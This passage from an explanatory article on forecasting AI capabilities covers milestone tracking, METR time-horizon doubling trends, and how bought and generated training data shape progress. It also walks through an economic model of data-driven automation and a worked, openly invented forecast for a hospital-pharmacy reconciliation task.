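| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute story | Close | Make a short film good enough for a festival | Not reached |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably reached | Make a ten-hour text adventure of high quality | Not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

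If the percentages were right, models should reach about four of the easier milestones and one of the harder ones by the end of December. With more than four months left, they had reached two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. The blogger concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. Ten predictions are too few to tell whether the percentages were accurate. The milestones were also chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

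### Trends that ignore the training data

The trend most widely used to predict when models will gain abilities uses no information about training data. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

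A task that takes a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work, is 5.9 times as long as a 27-hour task. That is about 2.6 doublings, so the trend reaches the task in roughly nine months, around August 2027. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured before 2024, it would take 18 months.

A more serious problem is that the task may be unlike those in METR's tests. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark estimates and OpenAI's internal figure, and closing it would take five doublings, or another 18 months at the current pace. The forecaster would also have to allow for reliability, since a model with a 160-hour time horizon still fails half the tasks of that length.

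The tasks used for measurement can also become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what the tasks could measure at the time. METR then had to build new tasks, which makes it harder to compare earlier results with later ones.

Time horizons agree well with other measures of general ability. Ho and colleagues' capability scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. Trends in these measures include the average effect of better data, since developers improve their data every year. But they would give the same date for two 160-hour tasks even if one had millions of public examples and the other had none.

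### Data that developers buy and build

The amount of data for a task changes over time, so a count of today's corpus can be a poor guide to what a model will train on in two years. Companies hire lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to produce training examples. Others build virtual workplaces with email, chat and a web browser, where a model can practise office work. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心.

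These investments make existing data a weaker predictor of future ability. Developers may spend heavily on a valuable task with little public data and nothing on a task with more data but no commercial value.

Using a model can also produce data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, built an economic model of this process. Every time the economy performs a task, it adds to the stock of data for that task, and the data never lose their value. Data on one task can also help with others. For a finite list of tasks, the productivity of AI on task *i* is

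$$\psi_i = f_i\left(\sum_j W_{ij} D_j\right)^{\eta}$$

*D*ⱼ is the amount of data from task *j*, and *W*ᵢⱼ is how useful those data are for task *i*. The constant η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data lose their value, and *f*ᵢ sets how productive a given amount of data is.

Suppose expense claims have 10 units of data and invoices have 100, and each unit of invoice data is worth 0.3 units of expense-claim data. Expense claims then have the equivalent of 40 units instead of 10. With η = 0.2, the spillover from invoices raises productivity on expense claims by 32%.

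Verifiability enters the equation through *f*ᵢ. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that a task generates useful data faster when its answers are easier to check. With η = 0.2, doubling a task's *f*ᵢ raises its productivity as much as multiplying its data by 32. This is the only work described here that puts data and verifiability in the same equation, but nobody has measured *f*ᵢ for any task.

In the model, a business automates a task when AI becomes cheaper than human labour, which may be long after AI can first do it. Whether AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks depends on how easily one task's output can replace another's. If substitution is difficult, the economy has to keep performing the tasks that AI does badly, and this produces the missing data. If it is easy, AI may end up confined to a few tasks with plentiful data. Spillovers rule out the second outcome if data from every task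 can improve AI at every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

Even when automation is eventually complete, it is slow in the long run. If capital doesn't grow, the share of tasks that people perform falls in proportion to 1/*t*^(η/(1−η)), where *t* is time. This share halves each time *t* grows 16-fold if η = 0.2, or each time *t* doubles if η = 0.5.

All of these results are theoretical consequences of the model's assumptions, and Farboodi and colleagues chose η = 0.2 for their illustrations instead of estimating it from data. They also call it a "substantial" assumption that productivity rises as a power of the inverse of loss. The evidence that companies buy data and build practice environments comes from news reports. These reports support the idea that data supply responds to investment, but not the predicted speed of automation.

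### A complete forecast for one task

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer wants to know when a model will be able to find every mismatch between orders, deliveries and prescriptions in a hospital pharmacy's monthly records. The task counts as solved when the model gets 90% of the months completely right on the first attempt. All the numbers are invented except the growth in effective compute.

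**From data mixture to loss.** The developer trains small models on a mixture with 1% stock records and accounts, and fits a formula for the loss on correct answers:

$$L = 0.50 + \frac{0.40}{C^{0.15}}$$

*C* is effective compute as a multiple of what the best current model used. That model has a loss of 0.90.

**From loss to accuracy.** Tests with many attempts give the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(30(L - 0.55))}$$

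| Effective compute | Loss | Accuracy before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 0.90 | 0.003% |
| 11 | 0.78 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 1% |
| 3,100 | 0.62 | 11% |

More pretraining on this mixture will never be enough. Even if the loss fell to its minimum of 0.50, accuracy would be only 82%.

The developer can plant known errors in real records, so a program can check the model's answers. Pilot experiments suggest that reinforcement learning will raise the model's success rate to 90% if it already succeeds about 1% of the time. The task therefore requires 100 times as much effective compute.

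**From scale to date.** At 15-fold growth a year, the wait is 1.7 years, which gives a date of August 2028.

The next table changes one link at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Source of uncertainty | Range | Effective compute required | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 2% too high or too low | 63 to 160 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Accuracy at a given loss | 2.5 times higher or lower | 40 to 300 | 1.4 to 2.1 |
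| Accuracy needed before reinforcement learning works | 0.1% to 11% | 11 to 3,100 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 10 to 50 | 100 | 1.2 to 2.0 |

Reinforcement learning contributes the most uncertainty. With a nearly perfect check, the developer might be able to start from a success rate of 0.1%, while a check that accepts some wrong answers might require a rate of around 10%. In this example, that difference changes the forecast by about two years. If the errors in the first three rows are independent, their combined range is 0.8 to 3.0 years. This is hardly wider than the range for reinforcement learning alone, so predicting the loss perfectly would barely improve the forecast.

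The range for growth uses the separate estimates from the three Llama families, multiplied by 2.5 for chips. Ho and colleagues' full range of 1 to 50 for algorithms would give a wait of 1.0 to 5.0 years and make growth the largest source of uncertainty, but the wait approaches five years only if algorithms almost stop improving.

These ranges don't account for the developer's decisions. If commissioned pharmacy records lowered the requirement by a factor of 20, about as much as practice questions did for MMLU, the wait would be about seven months, plus the time needed to produce the records. If nobody builds the practice environment, the forecast has no date, because pretraining on this mixture cannot get past 82%.
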